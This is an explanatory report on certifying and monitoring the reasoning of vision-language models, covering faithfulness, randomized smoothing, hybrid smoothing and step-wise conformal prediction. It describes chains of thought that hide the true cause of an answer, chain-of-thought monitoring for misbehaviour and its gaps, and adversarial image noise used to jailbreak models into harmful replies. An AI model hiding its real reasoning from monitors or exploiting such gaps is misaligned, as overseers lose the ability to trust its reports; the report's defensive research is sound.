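# Certifying and monitoring the reasoning of deployed multimodal AI models

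## What it means for a model's reasoning to be intact

A multimodal AI model takes more than one kind of input. The type that matters most here is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and forms, and inspect medical scans. Many VLMs write out some working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Whether it is one, and whether anyone can establish this for a deployed model, are separate questions from how often the answers are right.

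### From image to answer

Suppose a user uploads a scan of a medicine label with a printed dose of 5 mg and asks what double that dose is. The correct answer is 10 mg.

A VLM starts with a vision encoder, a neural network that divides the image into small squares, or patches, and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls these vectors visual tokens, after the text tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model works on. A connecting component then fits the visual tokens to the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design: an encoder, a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and a large language model. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors go into the language model's context alongside the word vectors.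 *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5, though trained on mixed text, images and video, still inserts visual tokens into the text stream.

Multimodal models compress images considerably before passing them to the language model. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, one for every 56 × 56 pixels. Qwen3-VL turns an image of the same size into 784 tokens, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). A small printed "5" may therefore share a single token with whatever is next to it on the label.

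The language model then produces text one token at a time. From everything in its context it computes a probability for each possible next token, the serving software picks one, and that token joins the context for the next round. With v for the visual tokens and t₁, …, tₙ for the text, including the user's question:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" is often enough to draw out a chain of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that reasoning models produce one without being asked. The extra text can help the model work out its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that one pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential computations, whereas some problems need more steps as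 they get harder. Writing down a partial result lets the model build on it in later passes.

But the formula does not require the model to use what it has written. The visual tokens, the question, any accompanying text and the chain of thought are all in the context when the model answers, and the answer can depend on any of them. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, represent this as two routes from the model's internal features to the answer, one through the written chain and one that bypasses it. Doubling 5 is easy enough that a model may not need the written route.

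A right answer is weak evidence of right reasoning. The model may have seen the same question in training and reproduced the answer from memory. It may have guessed from a familiar pattern, such as 10 mg being a common dose. Two mistakes may also cancel out. If the correct dose is 10 mg, a model that misreads the label as 20 mg and then wrongly halves the dose still gives the right answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) treats such cases as a problem of trust, since a score that counts only correct answers cannot reveal them. They matter because the memory, the guess or the pair of errors will not carry over to a different label. Uppaal and colleagues also show the reverse case, in which reasoning chains describe the image accurately but end in a wrong answer.

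### One label, five failures

The medicine label can go wrong in at least five separate ways. The table shows what a user would see in each.

| Case | Chain of thought | Answer | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound run | The label reads 5 mg. Twice 5 is 10. | 10 mg | None |
| Fault in the serving software | The label reads 5 mg. Twice 5 is 10. | 100 mg | Correct execution |
| Invisible noise in the image | The label reads 6 mg. Twice 6 is 12. | 12 mg | Stability |
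| Misread label | The label reads 8 mg. Twice 8 is 16. | 16 mg | Grounding |
| Invalid step | The label reads 5 mg. Doubling gives 5 × 5 = 25. | 25 mg | Validity |
| Answer taken from accompanying text | The label reads 5 mg. Twice 5 is 10. | 10 mg | Faithfulness |

**Correct execution** means that the operator is serving the intended model and that its computation runs without faults. Here a bug in the software that picks each token has added a stray zero. Anyone who saw only the text would blame the model's arithmetic, but the same model answers 10 mg on a working server. Finding the fault requires comparing the service with a reference run of the same model. Work on trustworthy reasoning tends to assume correct execution. For example, the survey by Wang and colleagues divides the field into truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, with no separate category for server faults.

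**Stability** means that small, irrelevant changes to the input do not change the answer. Stability fails if the model answers 10 mg for the clean scan but 12 mg for a copy with pixel changes too slight for a person to see. The second run also contains a misreading, but the stability failure is the difference between the two answers, so it can only be detected by comparing the runs.

A model can also misread a clean scan, and can do so every time. **Grounding** means that what a step states about the image is actually in the image. Uppaal and colleagues separate perception steps, which report something seen, from reasoning steps, which work on what earlier steps have established. Grounding applies only to perception steps. In the dose example, "The label reads 8 mg" is a false perception step, and "Twice 8 is 16" is a correct reasoning step.

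**Validity** means that each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. Nwadike and colleagues ask for steps that are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, to judging whether a step sounds plausible. Such a check catches the 5 × 5 error without using the image, but it also passes the chain that misread the label because it doesn't compare the steps with the image.

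For the last row, suppose the user also uploaded a pharmacist's note that gives the doubled dose as 10 mg, and the model took its answer from the note while its chain of thought attributes it to the label. The answer, the reading and the arithmetic are all correct, and the text is identical to that of the sound run. But the run lacks **faithfulness**, because the chain of thought does not reflect what caused the answer. Rereading the text cannot reveal this, but an intervention can. If we replace the label with one for 8 mg, leave the note unchanged and ask again, a model that relies on the label will answer 16 mg, while a model that copies the note will still answer 10 mg. Text-only models show the same pattern. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts, they often answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in the chain of thought.

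A faithful chain of reasoning can also contain errors. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) states in its instructions for judging chains that one with a wrong calculation can still be faithful. The model that misread the label as 8 mg may have described its reasoning accurately, if it did take the dose to be 8 mg and double it.

We chose these five properties to organize the literature, which has no standard set. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call its terminology "highly unstandardized" and propose four criteria. Two of them, groundedness and validity, closely match properties above. The others are coherence (whether earlier steps supply what a step needs) and utility (whether a step helps to reach the correct answer). The term "faithfulness" causes the most confusion. Many authors use it for agreement between a text and its source, so what Uppaal and colleagues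 call visual faithfulness is called grounding here. Other researchers use it for the link between the chain and the model's actual decision, but *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds several legitimate definitions even within that usage, and the choice among them changes the results. One definition counts a chain as faithful if it mentions the hint, so a chain that mentioned the pharmacist's note in passing would qualify, whatever role the note had played.

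This report uses "reasoning integrity" as the umbrella term for all five properties, but the term has other uses too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses it to mean faithfulness combined with resistance to manipulation. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses "integrity" to mean the stability of a model's estimates when the prompt pushes for a particular result. Advani's Reasoning Integrity Score rates the quality of the steps. The related concept of reasoning safety also has a published three-part definition. Two products advertised as having "reasoning integrity" may therefore have passed tests with little in common.

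### Certificates and monitors

A certificate is a statement about a system backed by a proof or a statistical bound under stated assumptions. For the medicine label, it might state that no change of at most one brightness level per pixel, in any combination of pixels, alters the answer to this scan. If the proof is correct, there are no exceptions within those limits. A monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm. A second VLM could reread every label and raise an alarm when its reading differs from the one in the chain of thought. It will miss some errors, because both models may misread the same smudge. It will also flag some sound readings. With a false-positive rate of 1% (the share of sound cases that set off an alarm), a service that handles 20,000 sound labels a day produces 200 false alarms a day that someone has to review.

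Monitors are appealing largely because they take much less computation than formal proof. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for building monitors, describes formal proof as extremely demanding and essentially infeasible for neural networks of practical size, and runtime monitoring as the lightweight alternative. Certificates are also limited to specific properties, so one that covers small changes in brightness does not cover a tilted scan. A certificate of stability does not show that the model's answers are correct either, since a model that always reads a scanned 5 as an 8 could be perfectly stable.

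*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that a runtime monitor is only as good as the representation it observes. A monitor that checks the arithmetic in the chain of thought takes "8 mg" as given and cannot detect an error in that figure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that reading a model's chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour misses some of it, and recommends using the method in addition to other safeguards. A monitor's performance depends on monitorability, which is how reliably an outside observer can infer a given property of a model's behaviour from its actions, text or internal state. Researchers have also defined the term formally.

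The two approaches can overlap. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes using a proof technique for monitoring, by running a robustness check on each input as it arrives. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) combines a slow analysis before deployment with a light check during operation. The analysis identifies the situations in which the module that chooses a robot's actions is provably safe. The check lets the module act freely in those situations. In all others, it inspects the proposed action and substitutes a safe one if necessary.

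### One input, an average, or the whole model

Guarantees also differ in how much they cover, and it is easy to take a narrow one for a broad one.

The brightness certificate concerns a single scan. Its general form is local robustness, which *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines for a network that assigns labels to inputs. For an input x₀ and a distance δ, the network is locally robust if

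‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies label(x) = label(x₀)

for every x. Nothing follows for the next patient's label, which is a different x₀ and needs its own proof.

Other guarantees hold on average. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, returns a set of candidate answers in place of one, say {5 mg, 6 mg}, and guarantees a minimum coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. It assumes exchangeability: one could shuffle the cases used to calibrate the method together with the new ones without changing their joint distribution. If Y is the true dose, C(X) the set for scan X, and α the tolerated error rate, the promise is

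P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is an average over all the scans that might arrive, so it can hide poor coverage for some of them. Suppose 900 labels are cleanly printed and 100 are handwritten. If the sets contain the true dose for 891 of the printed labels and 59 of the handwritten ones, overall coverage is 95%, but coverage for patients with handwritten labels is only 59%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this problem and a second one: the average also covers possible calibration data, so an unlucky batch can spoil nearly all later predictions without violating the guarantee. A guarantee for each individual would be preferable, but Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

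A statement about the model as a whole has to cover every possible input. For stability, this property is called global robustness, and it has to be defined carefully. If every pair of nearly identical images had to receive the same answer, no useful model would qualify, because one can turn a "5" into an "8" a few pixels at a time and the answer would have to stay the same at every step. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) raises this difficulty about inputs near the boundary between two answers. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) avoids it by considering only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. Proof is still very hard, because there are too many possible images to check each one. Some methods check local robustness on a sample of inputs and infer a probable bound for the rest, so the result holds for most inputs but is not guaranteed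 for every one.

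## Certifying an answer against small changes to the image

Local robustness covers only one input, but even that is beyond exact proof for a VLM. An exact verifier uses the network's equations to prove that no image in an allowed set changes the answer. Much of this work concerns networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input can be positive for some allowed images and negative for others, the verifier has to consider both cases. Fifty such units allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of these units, and a VLM is vastly larger than this example. A VLM also generates text, so a proof would have to cover every continuation that a changed first token might lead to. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025)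 note in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that most formal methods handle only models much smaller than those in practical use, and depend heavily on the architecture.

In September 2025, Seferis and colleagues instead applied randomized smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed this sampling method for image classifiers in 2019. It needs only the model's answers, so the proof does not depend on the model's size or internals.

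### Voting over noisy copies

The method replaces a single answer with a vote:

1. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Leave the text prompt unchanged.
2. Run the VLM on each copy.
3. Let a second language model sort the answers into groups.
4. Take the largest group and count its members.
5. From the count, compute p̄, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gives an answer in this group. The bound holds with confidence 1 − α. If p̄ is below one half, abstain. Otherwise return the group and the certified radius

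R = σ Φ⁻¹(p̄)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the normal distribution. It is 0 when p̄ is one half and grows without limit as p̄ approaches 1. The radius R is a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the outcome of a vote over infinitely many noisy copies.

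The reason is that noise around the original image and noise around a slightly altered one produce largely the same pictures. An attacker can change what the model answers for one particular picture, but not for most of the cloud at once. If the largest group has probability p at the original image, its probability after a change of length r is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This falls to one half exactly when r = σ Φ⁻¹(p). The bound holds for any model, even in the worst case.

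Step 3 adapts the method to a model that writes text. For the medicine label, "10 mg" and "The doubled dose is ten milligrams" are different strings, and counting each string separately would rarely produce a majority. Seferis and colleagues describe three ways of grouping answers: by meaning, by the command an answer gives to a robot, and by whether the answer is harmful. They tested only the last. Their experiments use 40 harmful requests from earlier work on attacks, such as one for a tweet presenting COVID-19 as a hoax. In those attacks, adversarial noise in an accompanying image gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, labelled LLaVA's answers as harmful or harmless.

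### How far the guarantee reaches

Most of their runs use σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. If the true probability of the group is p, all n answers fall in that group with probability pⁿ. When they all do, setting pⁿ equal to α gives the bound p̄ = α^(1/n). For 100 answers, the bound is 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. The last column of the table shows the radius spread evenly over a 336 × 336 colour image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

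| Answers in the largest group | Lower bound p̄ | Radius R | Even change per value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0.871 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 | 0.70 |

Such an image has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. Spread evenly, a radius of 0.75 allows each value to move by 0.75/√338,688 ≈ 0.0013, or about a third of one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If an attacker changes only a single patch of 14 × 14 pixels, the same radius allows each value in the patch to move by about eight steps.

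The brightness certificate imagined earlier for the medicine label, which allowed every pixel to change by one level, would need a radius of 2.28, larger than any in the table. Real attacks can often change the image much more. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence against attacks that may change every value by 16 levels, which on an image of this size can add up to a distance of 36.5.

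More noise gives a larger radius, since R is proportional to σ. With σ = 1, which Seferis and colleagues also tried, 10,000 matching answers certify a radius of 3.2. But on this scale even σ = 0.5 means noise with a standard deviation of 128 grey levels, and a small printed "5" is unlikely to stay legible. The votes would then split, or most would go to a wrong digit.

Testing on refusals hides this difficulty, because LLaVA can refuse to help with a bank robbery without looking at the picture, and in the attacks the picture may have nothing to do with the request. Noise reduces accuracy more on tasks that depend on the image. Xia and colleagues found that Gaussian noise cut the accuracy of the older LLaVA-1.5 from 92% to 69% on captions and from 92.4% to 80.4% on classification. The radii for refusals are therefore weak evidence about what smoothing could certify for a chart, a form or a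 scan.

Sampling luck can also produce a bound that is too high. With α = 0.001, this can happen in up to one run in a thousand, so an operator certifying 20,000 scans a day should allow for as many as 20 such cases daily.

### What the samples cost

Because the noisy copies do not depend on one another, a server can process many of them in parallel. On a machine with four Nvidia A100 processors, Seferis and colleagues measured about 1.6 seconds for any number of samples up to roughly 50, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. The time is constant at first because a single query leaves most of the hardware idle. They acknowledge that this may not hold in a commercial service, which fills the same batch with other users' queries. Such a service would need closer to 100 times the computation of one answer to process 100 samples.

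Earlier practice called for 10,000 to 100,000 samples, and much of the paper is about how few will do. If the largest group has a probability above about 0.7 for nearly all inputs, the average radius from n samples relative to that from a larger number N is approximately

(1 − 1.64 z/√n) / (1 − 1.64 z/√N)

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula predicts that 100 samples give 56% of the radius available from 1,000 samples and 49% of that from 10,000. In the experiments the shares were roughly 60% and 50%. The table above gives nearly the same ratios, 0.75 to 1.23 and 0.75 to 1.60, which is what one would expect if LLaVA's answers were close to unanimous for most requests.

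A second measure is certified accuracy, here the share of requests for which the vote is "harmless" with at least a given radius. With 80 to 100 samples, certified accuracy was about 10% lower than with 1,000 samples and about 15% lower than with 10,000. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.2, a second VLM, and for LLaVA with a different set of images.

Prompt 7, one of the requests shown individually, received no certificate because LLaVA's answers to it were mostly harmful. A handful of samples is enough to predict such a failure, so an operator can stop before the full run. The mathematics would certify a stable majority of harmful answers as well as a stable majority of harmless ones, so prompt 7 counts as a failure only because we know the model should refuse it.

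### Errors in the grouping model

The vote counts what Gemma 2 makes of LLaVA's answers, and Gemma 2 can be wrong. Seferis and colleagues prove a theorem to deal with this. Let p be the true share of harmless answers among noisy copies and q the share that the grouping model labels harmless. If the grouping model errs at the same rate ε in both directions, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

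If the observed share is q = 0.6 and the error rate is ε = 0.3, the true share is 0.75. The true share is larger because symmetric errors pull every vote towards an even split. The paper concludes that an operator who knows only that ε is below one half can ignore the errors and use the observed bound.

That conclusion fails when the grouping model errs more often in one direction than the other. Suppose it never flags a harmless answer but passes 30% of the harmful ones as harmless. Then q = p + 0.3(1 − p), and an observed share of q = 0.6 means a true share of p = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. Most of the answers are harmful, so a certificate of harmlessness would be invalid. Someone checking only the overall error rate would miss this, since it is just 17%. Such a bias is plausible, because a moderation model may well overlook disguised harm more often than it flags harmless answers.

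These errors matter much less when the vote is nearly unanimous. With an observed bound of 0.933 and the same 30% of harmful answers overlooked, the true share is still at least 0.90, and the radius shrinks only from 0.75 to 0.65. An operator could measure the two error rates separately and correct for them. A harder problem is that all n answers respond to the same request. If the grouping model fails to recognise one kind of harm, it may pass every harmful answer to that request and produce a unanimous vote, even if its average error rate is low. Seferis and colleagues assume near-perfect accuracy for this step and give no measured error rate for Gemma 2.

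The assumption is unnecessary if we treat the VLM and the grouping model as a single classifier. Ordinary smoothing theory then applies, and the certificate holds even when Gemma 2 makes mistakes. But the certificate covers only the label that Gemma 2 assigns, which may not match whether the text is actually harmful.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed system (the VLM, the noise, the grouping and the vote together). It does not extend to the original VLM, although Seferis and colleagues at one point describe the radius as a lower bound for that model as well. LLaVA could give a harmful answer to one exact image very close to the original and harmless answers to all the images around it. Random noise would practically never produce that exact image, so the vote would remain harmless and the certificate would be correct. A user who sent the image straight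 to LLaVA would still get the harmful answer. To benefit from the certificate, an operator has to serve the result of the vote, which means running the model many times for every query. In the harmful-or-harmless version, the vote outputs only a label, so the service must also decide which text to show.

The certificate does not cover the chain of thought either. For example, 100 noisy copies of the medicine label might all lead to "10 mg", but the model may have taken the dose from the label and doubled it in 60 runs and copied the pharmacist's note in the other 40. Grouping by final answer counts all 100 runs together and gives a radius of 0.75. A model that ignored the image and always copied the note would get a radius at least as large, because noise in the image cannot change an answer that does not depend on it. A model can therefore have a large certified radius with no grounding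 or faithfulness at all.

In principle, one could group the runs by an intermediate step, such as the dose each chain reports from the label, and certify the majority reading. The theorem would apply in the same way, but the experiments do not test this. The certificate would still show only that the reading is stable. Showing that it is correct requires a different kind of guarantee, such as the coverage that conformal prediction offers.

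### Smoothing the encoder instead of the answer

Two papers from 2026 extend the method in different directions. Xia and colleagues move the smoothing to an earlier point in the model. Their method averages the output of the vision encoder over noisy copies of the image, so the language model runs only once. The certificate concerns cosine similarity, a measure of whether two vectors point the same way, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let s be the average similarity between the encoder's output for noisy copies and its output for the clean image, and let S = (1 + s)/2. For any change to the image of length up to r, provided that Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds r/σ, the similarity between the smoothed output and the clean one is at least

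2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

For example, an encoder with s = 0.9 has S = 0.95. With σ = 0.5, its similarity stays above 0.5 for every change to the image shorter than about 0.49.

Off-the-shelf encoders do far worse than this. With σ = 0.5, the average radius within which similarity stays above 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, and 0.134 for its newer relative SigLIP 2. Xia and colleagues therefore leave the encoder unchanged and add two small trained networks, one that removes noise from the image before encoding and one that corrects the features afterward. This raised the average radii to 0.455 for CLIP and 0.514 for SigLIP 2. These figures come from 2,500 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 noisy copies each. Xia and colleagues report no confidence bound for their estimate of S, so the radii are also estimates, though the error should be small with so many samples.

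A stable encoder helps less when the next step has to make finer distinctions. SigLIP 2 had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at a radius of 0.5 when sorting photographs into 50 ImageNet classes. When it had to pick the right caption from the many in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, its certified accuracy was 7.1% at the same radius and noise level, compared with an accuracy of 67.7% without noise or attack. Many COCO captions resemble one another, so a small shift in the features can change which one ranks first. Telling a 5 from a 6 on a label is probably closer to picking a caption than to sorting photographs into classes.

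None of these certificates covers the text that a VLM generates. Xia and colleagues say that certifying the whole model would be difficult and take a lot of computation, and they test the defence on generated answers by attacking it. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a smoothed encoder that used only eight noisy copies of each image, and let attackers with full knowledge of the defence change every pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. Under the strongest attack, caption accuracy was 65% with the defence and 1% without it, and the attacker's success rate fell from 94% to 6%. On multiple-choice science questions, the defence raised accuracy from 22% to 43%, compared with 54% when nobody was attacking. Processing eight copies took only 0.89 seconds per image on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.53 seconds for one copy.

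These are good results for a practical defence, but a later, cleverer attack could overturn them. When the budget doubled to 32 levels, accuracy on image classification dropped from 87.2% to 35.2%. Eight samples are also too few for the kind of certificate described above, because at α = 0.001 even eight matching answers give a lower bound of only 0.42.

### Changing the image and the text together

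Seferis and colleagues hold the text fixed, but an attacker who can alter an image can often also add words to the prompt. Certifying the image and text separately does not rule out a combined attack, because both certificates rely on the same margin. Suppose 90% of noisy copies produce the majority answer. Changing only the image or only the text might lower that to 55%, leaving each change within its own certificate, but the two changes together can exceed the margin and reverse the vote. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove that separate guarantees do not combine in general, and derive a joint one.

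The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the part of the prompt that an attacker could have appended. It uses the share of noisy copies that keep the original decision to compute the lowest share that any attacker could force with up to d added tokens and an image change of length r. The certificate holds if this lowest share is above a threshold τ.

Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that classifies content as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They built 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes. In each example, the picture and the caption pass as safe separately but not together. On the roughly 100 examples where at least one method gave a useful certificate, smoothing the image alone certified an average radius of 3.99, and smoothing the text alone certified an average of 3.26 appended tokens. The joint method certified a radius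 of 3.76 with one appended token allowed, and an average of 3.07 tokens. These averages are only slightly lower than those for smoothing the image or text alone, but the joint protection weakens quickly as larger changes are allowed. With three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%, and from five tokens on, almost nothing could be certified.

It would be a mistake to set 3.76 beside the 0.75 or 1.60 of the earlier table. Delattre and colleagues do not use a majority vote. Their filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies come out unsafe, roughly one in 22,000. For the image-only case the radius becomes

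R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

and with τ = 0.000046 the second term alone contributes 3.91σ. An input on which the noisy copies split evenly would have a radius of zero under a majority vote and 3.91σ here. The low threshold makes sense for a filter that must not miss anything, but it guarantees only that flagged inputs stay flagged. It offers no protection against false alarms, and a filter that reacts to one unsafe verdict in 22,000 could raise many of them.

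The joint certificate is also slower. With 10,000 samples on an Nvidia H100, a newer processor than the A100, image-only smoothing took about 156 seconds per example and the joint version took about 500. A faster variant took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55. Running LLaVA-Guard takes nearly all of the time, since the certificate calculation takes less than a second.

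The noise also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on which tokens are noised. With an image noise level of 0.5 and a 25% chance of replacing each exposed token, LLaVA-Guard kept 94% of its accuracy when only appended tokens were exposed. When the attacker could change any word, the whole prompt had to be noised, and accuracy fell to 34%. The average certificate in that setting covered a third of a token, because changing one or two words is often enough to turn an unsafe meme into a safe one.

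## Certifying each reading step with conformal prediction

A model that always reads a 5 as an 8 can get a large certified radius from randomized smoothing, because its answer is stable. Conformal prediction addresses correctness instead, by producing a set of candidates guaranteed to contain the true value in at least a chosen share of cases. Most applications produce such a set only for the final answer. *Proof-of-Perception* (Fayyazi and Akrami, 2026) produces one for every intermediate step, so that a doubtful reading stays visible as two or three candidates and does not become a single wrong number that later steps build on. The system was presented in June 2026 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference.

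The system uses an open VLM with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write a short program for each question. The program can call a tool on part of an image, have the VLM combine earlier results, or return an answer. The tools include a text recogniser, an object detector and a chart parser. Software turns the program into a graph whose nodes are its steps. A node can output a string of text, a box around an object, a number from a chart or written reasoning. For the medicine label, one node would read the dose and another would double it.

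### From 19 labels to a threshold

Split conformal prediction needs calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model. For a label reader the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect n labels with known doses, here n = 19.
2. Run the reader on each label and compute a nonconformity score for the true dose. The score is high when the true dose fits the reader's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the reader assigns to the true dose.
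3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate δ and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold τ, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. With n = 19 and δ = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18.
5. For a new label, keep every candidate dose with a score of at most τ.

Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.85. On a new scan the reader gives 5 mg a probability of 62%, 6 mg 21% and 8 mg 12%. Their scores are 0.38, 0.79 and 0.88, so the set is {5 mg, 6 mg}. Doubling each dose gives the candidate answers {10 mg, 12 mg}.

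If the 19 calibration labels and the new one are exchangeable, the score of the new label's true dose is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the joint ranking. It is at most τ when it takes one of the first 18, which gives the guarantee of 18/20, or 90%. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives the general proof. The guarantee holds however accurate the model is, but a model that reads labels poorly gets a high threshold and large sets.

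The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so taking it literally would require a new calibration set for every new case, as *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes. With only 19 labels, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of later labels. Fayyazi and Akrami calibrate on 8,000 to 22,000 nodes of each type. With that many independent cases, coverage would typically vary by a third of a percentage point or less.

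### Spending computation on doubtful readings

After each node, a small trained controller chooses what to do next. Its inputs include the size of the candidate set, the type of node and the remaining budget. It has four possible actions:

- **Accept** keeps the set and moves on.
- **Retry** runs the node again with better settings, such as a higher-resolution crop.
- **Expand** adds nodes, for example to read parts of the label separately or to try a second tool.
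- **Abort** stops and returns "no answer" if the question looks unanswerable within the budget.

If the dose node returns {5 mg, 6 mg}, a retry at higher resolution might reduce the set to {5 mg}. Each question usually has a budget of 16 units. A tool call uses one unit, a high-resolution retry uses two, and a step in which the VLM combines results uses a quarter of a unit.

The strongest competitor in the tests was ProgVLM, which also writes programs that call tools but has no candidate sets. On questions about scanned documents, Proof-of-Perception got 78.6% exactly right using an average of 11.2 units of compute, compared with 75.0% and 13.9 units for ProgVLM. The same VLM answering directly, without tools, got 69.8% right using 0.25 units. Proof-of-Perception used about 45 times as many units as that, although the units are values set in advance and not measured running times.

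Fayyazi and Akrami also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and its F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. ChartQA contains questions about charts.

| Version | TextVQA, F1 | TextVQA, unsupported answers | ChartQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 | 9.3% | 87.8% |
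| Fixed rules in place of the trained controller | 72.1 | 10.7% | 87.2% |
| Candidate set for the final answer only | 71.1 | 11.9% | 86.2% |
| No candidate sets | 69.8 | 14.8% | 84.6% |
| ProgVLM | 69.7 | 15.1% | 84.1% |

The sets account for most of the improvement over ProgVLM, since the system is hardly better without them. The trained controller mainly saves computation, as fixed rules used 18% more.

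The figures for unsupported answers need more caution. Across five datasets, the results table shows 28% to 40% fewer than ProgVLM, while the paper's text gives 27% to 45%. An answer counts as supported if an accepted node's output backs it. If the text recogniser misreads the dose as 8 mg and the controller accepts that reading, the wrong answer "16 mg" counts as supported. Larger sets also support more answers. A node that holds {5 mg, 6 mg} backs both 10 mg and 12 mg, so part of the reduction may come from the measure itself. This problem does not affect the accuracy gains.

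Coverage was close to the 90% target for every type of node: 90.7% for text strings, 91.3% for boxes, 90.2% for chart numbers and 90.9% for reasoning in words. The set for the final answer contained the correct answer in 88.6% of cases. Fayyazi and Akrami say their theory does not guarantee this last figure.

### Why the step guarantees do not add up

Suppose an answer depends on five readings, each with a prediction set guaranteed to contain the true value in at least 90% of cases. If each set misses in 10% of cases and the misses never coincide, at least one set is wrong in 50% of cases. The union bound shows that this is the worst case, so the guarantee for all five readings together is only 50%. Dividing the tolerated error by the number of steps (the Bonferroni correction) gives a 90% guarantee overall, but each of the five steps then needs 98% coverage.

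| Steps | Joint coverage guaranteed if each step has 90% | Joint coverage if misses are independent | Coverage per step needed to guarantee 90% jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 98% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 99% |

Higher coverage produces larger prediction sets and needs more calibration data. Since k cannot exceed n, a 90% guarantee requires at least 9 calibration cases and a 98% guarantee at least 49.

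Joint coverage may be much better than the worst case. If one blurred patch spoils all five readings at once, the misses coincide and joint coverage can be as high as 90%. For two steps with error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability of at least one miss is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂

where p₁₂ is the share of cases in which both miss. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that for three or more steps even complete knowledge of these pairwise overlaps does not determine the joint risk. Li also shows when an operator may multiply the coverages, as in the table's third column. Each step must reach its target among the cases in which all earlier steps succeeded, which ordinary calibration does not ensure. In Li's experiments, language models first classified network traffic and then identified the variant of attack. With the Bonferroni correction,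 joint coverage averaged 92.7% against a target of 90%.

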